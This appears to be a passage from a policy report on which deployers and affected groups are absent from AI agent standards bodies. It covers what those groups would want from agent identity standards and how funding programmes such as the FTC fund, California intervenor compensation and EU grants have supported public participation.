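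These four cases cannot show how often the absence of deployers or users causes harm. People wrote about these disputes because somebody lost something and complained. Some standards suited hospitals or shops that had no part in writing them, because the vendors understood their customers, and those standards left no such record. Cases from disability access standards might look more encouraging.

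The cases are not fully independent either. The accounts of ad blocking and email filtering both come from Gamba and colleagues, who drew on other researchers' studies and chose technologies that had developed differently. They acknowledge that their cases come from the United States and Europe.

To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to choose a sample of standards without regard to how they turned out, record who took part in each, and check years later who had paid for what. The work on these four disputes includes no such study.

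### Simcoe's measure of delay

Larger samples are available on how a committee's membership affects its speed. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), later published in the *American Economic Review*, studied 2,601 IETF drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when companies moved into what had been a largely academic organisation.

Simcoe begins with a model of a committee in which each member has a favourite proposal and a proposal wins only if everyone accepts it. Some delay is worthwhile because the proposals improve over time. Delay becomes excessive when the winner gains an advantage, such as a head start in the market, and cannot easily compensate the others. Members then hold out for their own designs past the best time to agree.

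To measure commercial interest, Simcoe took the organisations on each working group's mailing list and calculated the percentage with a .com or .net address. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A simple comparison of commercial and academic groups would mislead, because commercial groups might also work on harder problems. So Simcoe used a second type of IETF document as a control. Informational and experimental documents go through the same publication process as standards, but they carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. In simplified form, the estimate is:

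days to publish = a × standard + b × commercial share + c × (standard × commercial share) + other factors

"Standard" is 1 for a standard and 0 for a control document. The term b captures anything that makes commercial groups slower or faster at publishing documents in general. The term c is the extra delay for standards for each percentage point of commercial share. Simcoe attributes this extra delay to conflict over who wins.

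In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with a delay of 7.8 days. Other versions of the analysis gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days. Participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. The delays were longest where technology was changing quickly and companies had products at stake, conditions that also apply to agent protocols. They were smallest for routing, the basic work of moving data around the network.

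Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer in the main estimate. Simcoe suggests that these authors are less able or willing to make concessions because they cannot trade a compromise on one standard for a favour on another. When Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, the effect shrank to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. Adding public-interest participants could slow a committee down, but this evidence is fairly weak.

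Simcoe did not measure how delay affected end users, and notes that a longer process might even help them, for instance by smoothing the change to a new technology. The study also cannot separate deployers from vendors, because a bank and a maker of network equipment both have .com addresses. The data end in 2003, well before companies such as Google became influential at the IETF.

Simcoe thinks the tension between speed and open participation may explain why companies increasingly set up consortia run by a few large firms. The Agentic AI Foundation partly fits this description, and the foundation's best-known protocol changes too quickly for BITS to have kept up.

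There is less evidence about the content of standards. Simcoe cites a 2008 study of wireless telecommunications by Aija Leiponen, which found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals at a standards body. Companies may succeed because of their connections, or good engineering may attract both allies and votes. The study covers companies that made proposals. To learn what an absent hospital or guesthouse lost, a researcher would need to know what it would have asked for, and the archives of drafts and emails do not contain that.

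## Which deployers and affected people are missing, and what would they ask for?

Most drafts of agent standards are unfinished, so the people writing them can still ask absent groups what they want. Which groups they need to ask depends on who already takes part.

In the table below, a vote means someone from the group can help decide an outcome at that venue. A seat means they can join the work but not vote, as is true for everyone at the IETF. A comment means they sent written views to NIST. The table classifies each organisation by its main business, so Amazon counts as a technology company even though it runs one of the world's largest shopping websites.

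| Group | NIST | IETF agent work | SC 42 | JTC 21 | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks and card companies | Comment | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | Vote for a shared board seat |
| Hospitals | No trace found; invited to a listening session | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found |
| Schools | No trace found; invited to a listening session | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found |
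| Small firms that use agents | Comment, on behalf of small app makers (ACT) | No trace found | No trace found | Seat (Small Business Standards) | No trace found |
| Local government | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found |
| Consumers | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | Seat (ANEC) | Seat (Consumer Reports) |
| Workers | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | Seat (ETUC) | No trace found |
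| Disabled people | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found |
| Website owners | No trace found | Seat (publishers, on AI Preferences) | No trace found | No trace found | No trace found |
| People outside rich countries | No trace found | Seat (few from Africa or Latin America) | Vote for some countries | Vote for a few poorer European countries | Vote through the Gates Foundation |

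"No trace found" means only that the available filings, minutes and member lists name nobody from the group. Some members may well have taken part, since most of the submissions to NIST remain unsorted and JTC 21's membership list is not public. Even a careful list can omit participants. Wallsten and Oh Lam's omitted the Future of Life Institute (2026), and a school district or a disability group could be omitted too.

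The marks also don't show that some places carry more rights than others. ANEC, the European consumer body, has a guaranteed place at JTC 21. A disability federation doesn't, but it could apply to join as a partner or liaison organisation. If accepted, it would mostly be an observer, though it could read working documents and submit technical contributions.

The votes in the last row provide less representation than they appear to. Serbia, Turkey and North Macedonia vote in the European committees, but no African or Latin American country does. The Gates Foundation is an American philanthropy, and people in poor countries did not choose it to represent them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-phase plan for standards bodies, with faster drafting in the second phase and broader representation in the fifth. If standards bodies followed that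 order strictly, many newcomers would join after others had written the standards.

### Large banks are unusual deployers

Financial companies have much better access to this work than other deployers. JPMorgan Chase filed with NIST and, as a gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, helps elect a board member. Banks also reach specialists who design login systems through the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards and has a group on AI agents. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) lists financial institutions, technology companies and security vendors among its members' employers.

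Banks have more reason to attend standards meetings than many other deployers do. Regulators require them to keep detailed records, fraud costs them money directly, and they already employ people who understand credentials.

Hospitals and schools take part mainly through NIST's listening sessions, where the agency chose the participants. Small firms are represented by associations such as ACT, whose members make apps and may have different needs from a shop that only uses them. Local governments have organised separately through the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. Its members share a template for collecting standard facts from AI vendors about their products. The template helps a city when it buys an agent, but not when a resident's agent contacts the city.

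A large bank is also a poor guide to what other deployers want. It has to verify its customers, so strong proof of identity suits it. A school would probably want its agents to reveal as little as possible about pupils, and a public library might prefer to answer an agent's question without knowing who sent it.

Even specialists find the work hard to follow. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, describes two independent proposals for authorising agents that are both called AAuth. One is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. The IETF's WIMSE group is working on a third effort, and more drafts keep appearing. Flanagan wrote a guide to them partly to make sense of them herself. A hospital would need to work out which proposal mattered before it could comment on any of them.

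### An identity standard, one choice at a time

In NIST's concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues limited the first project to agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control. They left out external agents from untrusted sources and said later versions could cover public-facing agents and agents that belong to individuals. They suggested using the agents for office work, security and software development.

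Starting with enterprise uses is sensible because a company can test a system on its own staff before using it with strangers. This scope covers a hospital whose own agent updates patient records, but not yet a shop that receives a stranger's agent, a customer who has to deal with a company's agent, or a disabled person whose agent visits other people's websites. Designs that suit an employer and its staff could become the default for these cases too. The Digital Chamber, a trade association for digital asset companies, asked NIST to include consumer and government uses from the start, arguing that a standard covering only enterprises would have gaps "from day one" (Beaudet and Rufrano, 2026).

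Few of the missing groups have published views on agent identity, so most of what they would want is inferred from their work and the laws that apply to them. The exceptions are the public statements named below.

#### Who issues the credentials?

A credential is a signed statement that a website or another system can check. The issuer might be an employer, an AI company, a bank or a specialist service, and the recipient has to decide which issuers to trust. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends using trust anchors, which are authorities that vouch for other issuers by signature, instead of lists that each company maintains by hand. It expects large organisations to run their own trust anchors and smaller ones to use someone else's as "trust-as-a-service".

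A hospital would probably want to issue credentials itself to any agent that can open patient records. American health privacy rules already require it to give each user of its electronic records a unique identifier. The hospital would also need a way to judge credentials issued elsewhere, such as those of a patient's or insurer's agent.

A small shop would gladly leave this work to a supplier, but it would want to be able to change suppliers without losing access to customers' agents. A disabled person who relies on an agent would have a similar worry if an AI company were the only issuer, because a suspended account could also shut them out of shops and public services.

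Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task. A guesthouse owner would want a lasting identity, to recognise an agent that had caused trouble before. The traveller using the agent might prefer a temporary one, which would make it harder for companies to profile them.

#### What goes in the log?

Many people now let agents log in as them, using their passwords. Members of the OpenID group reported that insurance companies had agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The records then show the adjuster making the decision, so if the agent wrongly rejects a claim, the adjuster may be unable to prove that the agent did it. The group called separate identities for agents its most important recommendation, and adjusters would presumably ask for them too.

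Other parts of the log could harm the same adjuster. The OpenID group wants records that run from the prompt, through each call to another system, to the final action. Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users and track the source of their prompts. Such a log would also show when the adjuster works, what they ask for help with and how often they overrule the agent.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, said in its 2017 principles that workers must have access to, and influence over, the data collected on them. For AI agents, this might mean logs that identify each employee by a code, which managers could match to a name only after an incident. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to make logs tamper-proof, but not who may read them or how long an employer may keep them.

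A hospital would want enough detail to tell which agent opened a patient's record and on whose authority, but it would probably not want its software vendor to hold a second copy of that patient's data.

A customer dealing with a company's agent would want their own copy of the exchange. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given about bereavement fares to Jake Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot. A customer who speaks to an agent by phone, or whose own agent handles the conversation, may have no record unless the standard provides one to both sides.

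#### Who can revoke access?

Members of the OpenID group say some companies store agents' access tokens that last four months. The members want most tokens to expire within minutes, so that a thief has little time to use one. They also want systems to "fail closed", or refuse access when they cannot verify a credential. Otherwise an attacker could break the check and get in through the fallback.

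A hospital would want most of this, but a refusal at night could delay treatment. US rules require hospitals to have a procedure for accessing electronic records in an emergency. A hospital would therefore want an override that staff can use immediately and that leaves a clear record for later review.

A shop would want to block a troublesome agent without waiting for the issuer to act. It would also want a warning before anyone revoked its own agent's credential during a busy week. Customers would want to cancel an agent's authority in one place. This is difficult when the agent has passed the task to other agents because, according to the OpenID group, existing token formats do not clearly represent a chain of agents.

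Someone who uses an agent because of a disability would want a reason and a quick way to appeal when a service cuts off the agent's access. Most customers whose shopping agent is wrongly cut off can do the shopping themselves, but some disabled customers would have to find another person to do it.

#### Who pays for the checks?

Someone has to pay for the software that verifies agents, the staff who run it and the time they spend handling mistakes. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A small shop would want basic verification included free with its website or payment service. A hospital would probably want the cost included in its suppliers' contracts, where it can compare prices, and checks that work with older record systems.

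Website encryption is a hopeful precedent for agent credentials. Small sites often had to pay a company for the certificate that lets browsers verify them. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that Mozilla and the EFF helped found, began issuing free certificates, funded partly by technology companies. Large companies had a reason to fund it because they benefited from a more secure web. Agent credentials may cost more to issue if the issuer has to verify a person or a business rather than just control of a web address.

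NIST plans to use commercially available products in its example, which makes it easier to copy for organisations that can buy them. A two-person shop would need someone to build the same checks into a service it already uses.

#### What happens when a person looks like a bot?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that current bot detection is mainly designed to block automation and cannot confirm that a person has authorised an agent. The coalition wants standards that distinguish people, authorised agents and malicious bots.

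Many disabled people already fail such tests. Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A W3C note says that such tasks inherently exclude many people with disabilities. In WebAIM's 2024 survey, users of screen readers, which read pages aloud, ranked CAPTCHA as the most problematic item on the web.

Someone who controls a computer by voice, or has an agent fill in forms, may look like a bot to a website that wants them as a customer. They would probably ask for a way to get past bot checks without solving a puzzle, and a person to contact if it fails. Whether they would want a credential that marks their software as assistive is harder to guess, because it would also reveal a disability. In a 2014 WebAIM survey, most respondents were comfortable with websites detecting their screen readers, but some blind accessibility specialists opposed the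 idea.

Website owners want agents to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. A disabled customer who relies on an agent to shop might side with Perplexity, because a shop that can recognise agents can also block them all. A guesthouse owner would probably side with Amazon but could not afford a similar lawsuit.

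Customers who contact a company may be dealing with an AI agent instead of a person. They would want to know when this is the case and to be able to reach an employee. NIST's project addresses how systems identify agents to one another, but a customer on the phone has no software to check an agent's credential.

### Can developers anticipate these needs?

Vendors have already asked for several things that the missing groups would want. Separate agent identities would protect the insurance adjuster, and acting on the coalition's criticism of bot detection would help disabled customers. No union or disability group was on the list of filers.

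Developers tend to anticipate a need well when the problem appears in a product they sell and a paying customer complains. For example, shared passwords make a bank's records unreliable, so the bank buys identity software.

Developers do less well in settings they have not seen. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment shows that a test in the developer's office can miss what happens when other people use the product.

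Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the information gaps between companies that build models, companies that turn them into products, and deployers. For example, a developer may never learn how the night shift works at a hospital that uses its model.

Indirect representation is weakest when the buyer's interests conflict with someone else's. An employer who buys monitoring software may ask for more detailed logs, and the vendor has a commercial reason to supply them. The vendor could predict the employees' objections and still supply the logs.

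Developers can fairly reply that a standard containing every group's wishes might be too complicated to implement. An emergency override also gives attackers another way in. Hospitals would need to explain when staff use it, so that engineers could make it as narrow as possible.

### Do regulators represent the public?

Regulators can protect people who never attend a standards meeting. Any vendor selling record systems to American hospitals has to allow for emergency access, whether or not a hospital helped write the standard. German law gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over technology that can monitor staff, so an employer there could not simply switch on every logging option a standard offered.

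This works best when an existing law covers the harm and a regulator checks the standard while its authors can still change it. The California Privacy Protection Agency filed with NIST on agent security, but its remit is privacy in one state, so it can only partly stand in for a patient, a worker or a guesthouse owner elsewhere.

Regulators cannot make up for the absence of deployers and affected people when lawmakers have left the difficult decision to the standards bodies. ANEC points out that the AI Act does not define "unwanted bias", so the committees have to define it, and a regulator that later applies their standard will be using their definition.

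Enforcement may also come late. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate the AI Act's division of responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. The shortage would be worse for a small country whose citizens use agents that foreign companies built to foreign standards.

Public agencies also have particular missions, and NIST's is largely to help industry. The agency can consult consumers and workers, but its staff do not represent them in the way that a consumer regulator or labour inspectorate might.

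### Will markets correct the errors?

Competition can still improve agent identity standards because no design has won. Large buyers such as banks can choose which of the rival proposals Flanagan describes to support. Small firms benefit too if they can switch suppliers easily. A shop that pays too much for checks on agents might move to a payment service that includes those checks.

This works only if whoever is harmed notices the harm and can choose something else. Mistakes in bot detection often go unnoticed. A shop that blocks a blind customer's agent sees another blocked bot, not a lost sale, so it has no reason to complain to its supplier. An employee whose logs feed a performance score can't switch to other software, because the employer chose it.

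Markets can also be slow to fix well-known problems. The OpenID group says identity specialists recognised years ago that static API keys (long-lived secret codes that give software access to a service) were an unacceptable risk for human users. In March 2026, most AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required these keys for direct access to their models. Their customers include large firms with skilled security staff, so a lack of informed buyers does not explain the delay.

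Switching becomes harder after a standard spreads. A small shop might then be free to reject the standard but lose customers whose agents accept nothing else. Small banks similarly worried that a limit on large banks' debit card fees would set the price for them too.

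## Does paying for participation work?

A small shop could object to a bad standard before it spreads if someone paid for its time, or for an expert to speak on its behalf. Governments have made such payments since the 1970s.

Whether these payments work depends on whether one expects them to bring in groups that would otherwise stay away, help groups support their requests with better evidence, or change the final text. Attendance is easy to count, and anyone who reads the record can judge the evidence. An effect on the text is much harder to show, because one would have to know what the text would have said without the funded group.

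Carpenter and colleagues found that expertise explains part of wealthy companies' success, which suggests that paying for experts could help. But they studied companies that bought their own expertise, not groups that received a grant.

### The Federal Trade Commission's fund

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 required it to make its hearings on rules more formal, including cross-examination of witnesses, which made taking part more expensive. The same law let the FTC pay for participants' lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs.

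Applicants had to represent an interest that nobody else would represent adequately and that the FTC needed to hear to reach a fair decision. They also had to be unable to afford to take part effectively. The FTC accepted that a group could meet the last condition even if its members had a lot at stake in total, as long as each member's stake was too small to justify the cost of taking part. Guesthouse owners who get unwanted enquiries from agents are in this position.

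Barry Boyer examined the programme's first four years in his 1981 study, *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings*. By February 1979 the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings, which is more than $8 million in today's money. Nearly half was for lawyers and related costs. Thirty groups received awards, but eight of them got about 65% of the money.

This concentration arose partly because FTC officials leaned towards using the law to get better evidence, though it could also be read as a way to hear from more of the public. They preferred applicants who could run a survey or cross-examine an economist, usually groups that had done so before. Groups that applied at least three times succeeded more than 80% of the time. There were also few groups to choose from, as estimates at the time suggested the whole country had fewer than a hundred consumer advocacy organisations.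 Two of the regular recipients told Boyer they would not take part again, partly because the work disrupted everything else they did.

#### Who chose the recipients?

At first the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection awarded the money, on the advice of a committee made up largely of its own managers. The bureau's staff also drafted the proposed rules and argued for them at the hearings, so they had a reason to fund their allies.

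Boyer looked for signs of this in 84 early decisions. The FTC agreed with the staff in 72% of the cases where the staff made a recommendation, and with the officer who presided over the hearing in 79% of cases. Boyer found little evidence that the staff controlled the awards, but they did influence who applied. The FTC did not advertise the fund at first, so many groups heard about it only from the staff.

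The FTC later published detailed criteria, limited contact between staff and applicants, and moved the programme to its General Counsel's office. Boyer thought having enough staff with the right skills did more for impartiality than the move did. If the Agentic AI Foundation paid people to join its working groups, it would face a similar conflict, because the companies that write the protocols would be choosing who got paid to criticise them.

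#### What the money achieved

The fund did little to change who attended. Industry's share of witnesses fell from 52% in hearings before the Act to about 37% in the first nine hearings after it, but mostly because more experts and government officials testified. Only 6% of the witnesses Boyer surveyed expected a consumer group to cover their costs, while FTC staff paid for more than twice as many.

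The fund did more to improve the quality of the arguments. The consumer groups' lawyers were often more experienced than the FTC's, and they questioned witnesses on points the staff had not fully explored. Boyer doubted that the groups could have mastered the huge hearing records without the money. However, the groups did very little before the hearings, when participants proposed which disputed facts the FTC should examine. Of the 94 proposals in the seven rulemakings he studied most closely, industry filed 78 and consumer groups filed one.

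Boyer concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the funded groups had changed any rules. Only one of the seven rules was final when he finished collecting data, and there was no objective way to measure one participant's influence.

ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, paid for Boyer's study and concluded in 1979 that the FTC appeared to be running the programme faithfully and efficiently. That finding concerns administration and does not settle whether the money improved the rules.

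#### Whom did the groups speak for?

Industry lawyers questioned whether the funded groups represented anyone. At a hearing on eyeglass advertising, one lawyer asked a witness from San Francisco Consumer Action how many consumers she represented. She said the group had 3,200 paying members and that about twenty people had worked out its position, without a vote.

Boyer thought it made no sense to expect a group to poll its members on every issue, because elected politicians do not either. He suggested that funders check that a group gets a substantial part of its income from members or public donations and tells these supporters what it has argued for, so that members who disagree can leave. This would work for an association of guesthouses, but not for hotel receptionists who belong to no organisation.

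The same hearings showed that consumer groups do not all want the same thing. The proposed rule would have lifted bans on advertising the price of glasses. The California Citizen Action Group presented a survey suggesting that truthful advertising would help people choose. San Francisco Consumer Action warned that the rule might have little effect, because its study of Arizona, where such advertising was already legal, had found almost none. A third funded group then attacked the credibility of the San Francisco group's witness. The FTC learned more from this dispute than it would have from a single official consumer representative.

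#### How the programme ended

By 1979 the fund was under attack in Congress. Critics called it a "slush fund" and complained that almost all the money went to groups that supported the FTC's proposals. They exaggerated, since in two cases new FTC staff recommended much weaker rules, leaving the funded groups at odds with the agency. The FTC's chairman replied that businesses could deduct the cost of opposing a rule from their taxable income.

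In 1980 Congress limited each recipient of the FTC's participation fund to $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 per year, and reserved a quarter of the fund for businesses that a rule would regulate. The fund survived these changes, but the FTC then largely stopped writing new consumer rules, so the fund had little participation left to pay for. Congress repealed the funding power in 1994. Similar programmes at other agencies also faded. According to testimony published by FERC (2021), the US energy regulator, the movement declined as quickly as it had begun, and Congress never adopted a general policy on paying participants.

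The FTC's case only partly supports the idea that governments cut such programmes when they start to work. Congress was angry about the agency's rules in general, and nobody had shown that the funded groups had changed any of them. But a fund that pays critics of an industry will look one-sided to that industry, and it is easy to cut if it depends on an annual budget.

### California's utility cases

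California has avoided that weakness by taking the money from utility bills. In 1981, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, began awarding payments to groups that represent customers in its cases. A state law has governed the payments since 1985. The utility usually pays the group and then recovers the cost through customers' rates.

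A group must give notice early in a case that it intends to claim payment. To qualify, it must show either that it could not afford to take part without undue hardship or that each member's stake is small compared with the cost. It can submit its claim, with detailed time records, within 60 days of the final decision.

The commission pays only for a "substantial contribution", meaning that the group's facts, legal arguments or policy recommendations substantially helped the commission decide. The group doesn't have to win. In one case, the commission rejected a group's argument but paid for it because it had offered a unique point of view that enriched the discussion.

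The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) reviewed the programme's awards for 2008 to 2012, when the commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims. The commission reduced 80% of the claims and paid $4.9 million less in total than the groups had requested. Ten groups received 84% of the money, including The Utility Reform Network (TURN), which received about half. Disability Rights Advocates, which is missing from the agent standards work, received $1.3 million, so it has regularly participated in a field that pays for its time.

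The auditor examined 20 awards in detail and found that they generally followed the law. The groups involved represented a wide range of interests, including those of low-income customers, minority customers, particular regions and the environment.

#### Evidence that groups changed decisions

California has better evidence of influence than the FTC because California's commission must explain in writing what a group contributed before it can pay that group. In one case about a utility's rates, the commission estimated that a group's work had saved customers $354 million and awarded the group $784,000. In another, it estimated savings of about $130 million and awarded $586,000.

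These figures come from the commission's own decisions, and the auditor chose them as examples, so they do not show what a typical award achieves. The state's own customer advocates, who had 137 authorised posts in 2012, took part in many of the same types of cases, so it is hard to credit a saving to one group. Savings are easier to estimate for an electricity price than for a rule about what an agent logs.

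The requirement for a written explanation would also work well for agent standards. The IETF and the Model Context Protocol project both keep public records of who proposed what. An independent reviewer could use them to judge whether a funded person had helped the group reach its decision, even if the group rejected their proposal. Paying for rejected arguments would be important, because otherwise people might stick to small edits that nobody would oppose.

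#### Late payments

State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim. It met this deadline for 6% of claims, and 30% of its decisions were more than six months late. The auditor warned that the delays might discourage some groups from taking part. The delays probably favour large, established groups, which can pay their staff while they wait.

The commission also lacked formal procedures for checking the qualifications of the lawyers and experts it paid for, and it miscalculated the interest it owed on late awards. Of the $42,000 the auditor checked, about $40,000 was an overpayment. In a later response, published in the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*, the commission said it could meet the deadline when it had enough staff, but that one of the two units involved was still understaffed.

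Another drawback of paying participants afterward is that a case may never reach a decision. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, companies affiliated with AT&T challenged awards to TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology for their work on a proposed merger. The commission had dismissed the merger case as moot, so the companies argued that the groups could not have helped it decide anything. Similarly, a funded participant could spend a year on an agent protocol that its authors then abandon. The FTC dealt with the cash problem by allowing advance payments, although some groups still complained that the money came late.

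Other states have since set up similar schemes. *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making*, a review by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), reports from Michigan that steady funding can influence regulators' decisions. EDF campaigns on energy, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also lists the timing of payments as a structural problem.

### The four bodies the EU pays for

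The EU funds standing organisations instead of paying for work on individual cases. The four Annex III organisations (ANEC, ETUC, ECOS and Small Business Standards, or SBS) can receive grants for running costs as well as specific projects. They can therefore keep staff long enough to follow a standard for several years and learn how the committees work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out who is eligible for funding. The body for small firms, for example, must be a non-profit independent of government, with a mandate from non-profit organisations representing small firms in at least two-thirds of member states. Similar conditions apply to the other three. These rules give the funded bodies a better claim to speak for a group than most of the FTC's recipients had.

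A mandate does not guarantee that a body speaks for everyone in its group. Small firms that sell AI and small firms that use it can disagree about who should keep an agent's logs, and SBS has to represent both. A guesthouse association may have given SBS a mandate through a national federation without discussing agents.

#### Dependence on one funder

The grants come from the Single Market Programme, which covers the period of the EU's current long-term budget, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Single Market Programme 2021-2027* (2025). The law behind the programme allots about €220 million to standards over those seven years. That sum also has to fund the European standards organisations and work on financial reporting standards.

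ANEC (2025) says that the paperwork attached to EU money keeps growing and that it has to accept this because it has no other source of funding. It also quotes the Commission's evaluation, which found that the four bodies depend on this money to stay active. They would therefore be in serious trouble if the next budget left them out.

Relying on Commission grants could also make these organisations reluctant to criticise the Commission, which requests the standards and reviews the drafts. They do still speak out in public. ANEC has joined BEUC in calling for new limits on what the EU leaves to standards bodies. When the EU consulted on revising the regulation in December 2025, ECOS (2025) asked for stable funding and for alternatives to the usual voting system, to make up for civil society's limited representation. In a milder joint statement, three small-business organisations called the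 regulation sound but asked the EU to apply its rules on participation more effectively (SBS, EBC and SMEunited, 2024).

#### Access without a vote

EU support has clearly helped the four bodies take part in standard-setting, though without a vote. The evidence that they change the texts of standards is much weaker. The European Commission's (2016) review of the regulation drew on reports from the standards organisations and the funded bodies, neither of which is an independent judge of the results.

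Much of the drafting also happens outside the committees that the funding gives access to. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) reports that by June 2023 about 34% of CEN's standards had originated at ISO and 74% of CENELEC's at IEC. To take part directly at ISO or IEC, a European consumer or worker body must apply separately to each committee, which votes on whether to accept it. Consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in ISO's technical work.

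A funded group can therefore join after most of the text has been written, just as the FTC's groups joined after others had chosen the issues. So grants for work on agent standards in JTC 21 would do little unless they also paid for people to follow SC 42.

### ANEC's AI task force

ANEC has tried to reach the people who do have votes. In February 2025 it set up a task force of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. According to ETUC, the task force was meant to prepare them to join their national committees on AI standards. They were also to help ANEC's existing experts draft comments for national use.

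The money came from the European AI & Society Fund, not the EU. The Mercator Foundation had supported an earlier project on AI standards, which ANEC ran with BEUC from 2022 to 2024. These grants make ANEC less dependent on the EU for its AI work, but they are short compared with the time it takes to write a standard.

The task force met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and talks with officials from the EU's AI Office and CEN-CENELEC's management centre. In October, ANEC used separate funding to hold an online training session for civil society groups on fundamental rights in AI standards. That project was also meant to produce a checklist that groups could use to assess draft standards during public enquiries.

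ANEC's account of the task force describes the people it recruited and trained, but does not name any clause they changed. This is not strong evidence of failure, because the experts had less than a year to join national committees before a main draft on logging and human oversight was due for public enquiry, and JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential. But there is also no public evidence of success beyond attendance and training.

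ANEC could produce better evidence cheaply. It could publish the comments its experts sent to national committees, record which ones each country adopted, and compare the comments with the published standard. The confidentiality rules should not prevent this, because ANEC would be publishing its own requests, not other members' remarks. The comparison would also show where requests failed, so if most never got past the national committees, ANEC could focus its effort there.

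### What one participant would cost

None of these programmes shows what it would cost to keep one person involved in agent standards, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that a consumer group or hospital association wants to follow one IETF working group for a year. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- The participant spends 8 hours a week for 44 weeks reading drafts and emails, writing comments and joining calls, which comes to 352 hours.
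- The three main IETF meetings take 40 hours each, or 120 hours.
- Consulting the people the participant represents takes 4 hours a month, or 48 hours.
- An employee costs $80 an hour, including taxes and office costs, and an outside specialist costs $200.
- Each trip costs $2,500 for travel, hotel and meals, and each registration costs $800.

The total is 520 hours, or a little under a third of a full-time job.

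| Type of participant | Time | Travel | Fees | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, remote, with fees waived | $41,600 | $0 | $0 | $41,600 |
| Employee, in person | $41,600 | $7,500 | $2,400 | $51,500 |
| Outside specialist, in person | $104,000 | $7,500 | $2,400 | $113,900 |

The specialist's rate is in line with past practice. In 1977 the FTC paid experienced lawyers up to $42 an hour, or more than $200 in today's money. The number of hours is the least certain assumption. At 4 hours a week instead of 8, the employee who attends in person would cost about $37,000.

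Working time accounts for about 80% of the cost of an employee who attends in person, and travel and fees account for the other 20%. Waiving registration fees or funding only travel therefore helps but leaves most of the barrier in place, because the participant's employer still has to give up nearly a third of someone's working year.

Sending nine employees in person, the same number as in ANEC's task force, would cost about $465,000 a year, compared with the $350,000 that one platinum member pays the Agentic AI Foundation. Placing one person in each of the five main venues would cost roughly $260,000 a year if the other four cost about as much as the IETF. A government or a large foundation could afford this, but most of the missing groups could not.

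Groups could save money by sharing a participant. A hospital association and a nurses' union might both be happy for the same person to argue for emergency access to patient records, but they would probably need separate people to discuss how closely an agent's logs should track individual nurses.

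## Do balance rules, outreach and public panels work?

Paying participants is a yearly expense, so many governments and standards bodies rely on cheaper remedies. They cap the share of seats one interest can hold, reserve places for absent groups, explain drafts in plain language, or ask a sample of the public for its views.

### Balance rules

ANSI mostly accredits other organisations that write standards. It approves their documents as American National Standards if the organisations follow its procedural rules, the *Essential Requirements*. Under these rules, no single interest category, person or organisation may dominate the process. By ANSI's traditional test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. Each organisation defines its own categories but must consider at least producers, users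 and people with a general interest.

The result of this test depends heavily on how the organisation classifies people. JTC 21 does not follow ANSI's rules, but it illustrates the problem. In the list that Corporate Europe Observatory compiled, companies held 38% of the places and consultancies 17%. If these are separate categories, the committee passes the majority test but fails the one-third test. If consultants count with the companies that may be paying them, their combined share is 55% and the committee fails both.

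The group that decides the text of the Model Context Protocol would fail ANSI's balance rules either way, because at least five of its eight voting members work for Anthropic, AWS or OpenAI. Those rules don't apply to the protocol, because it is not an American National Standard.

Federal policy has a similar principle but sets no percentages. Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. It expects the bodies that write these standards to involve a broad range of parties and let no single interest dominate their decisions. Agencies may still use standards from bodies that lack this balance.

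A committee can satisfy every interest category on paper and still leave out people its standards affect. JPMorgan Chase and a family guesthouse would both count as users of agents, so a few banks could fill the user seats. A consultant could sit under general interest while a vendor pays most of their fees. ANSI also requires a test for dominance only if someone directly affected complains in writing, which an absent group is unlikely to do.

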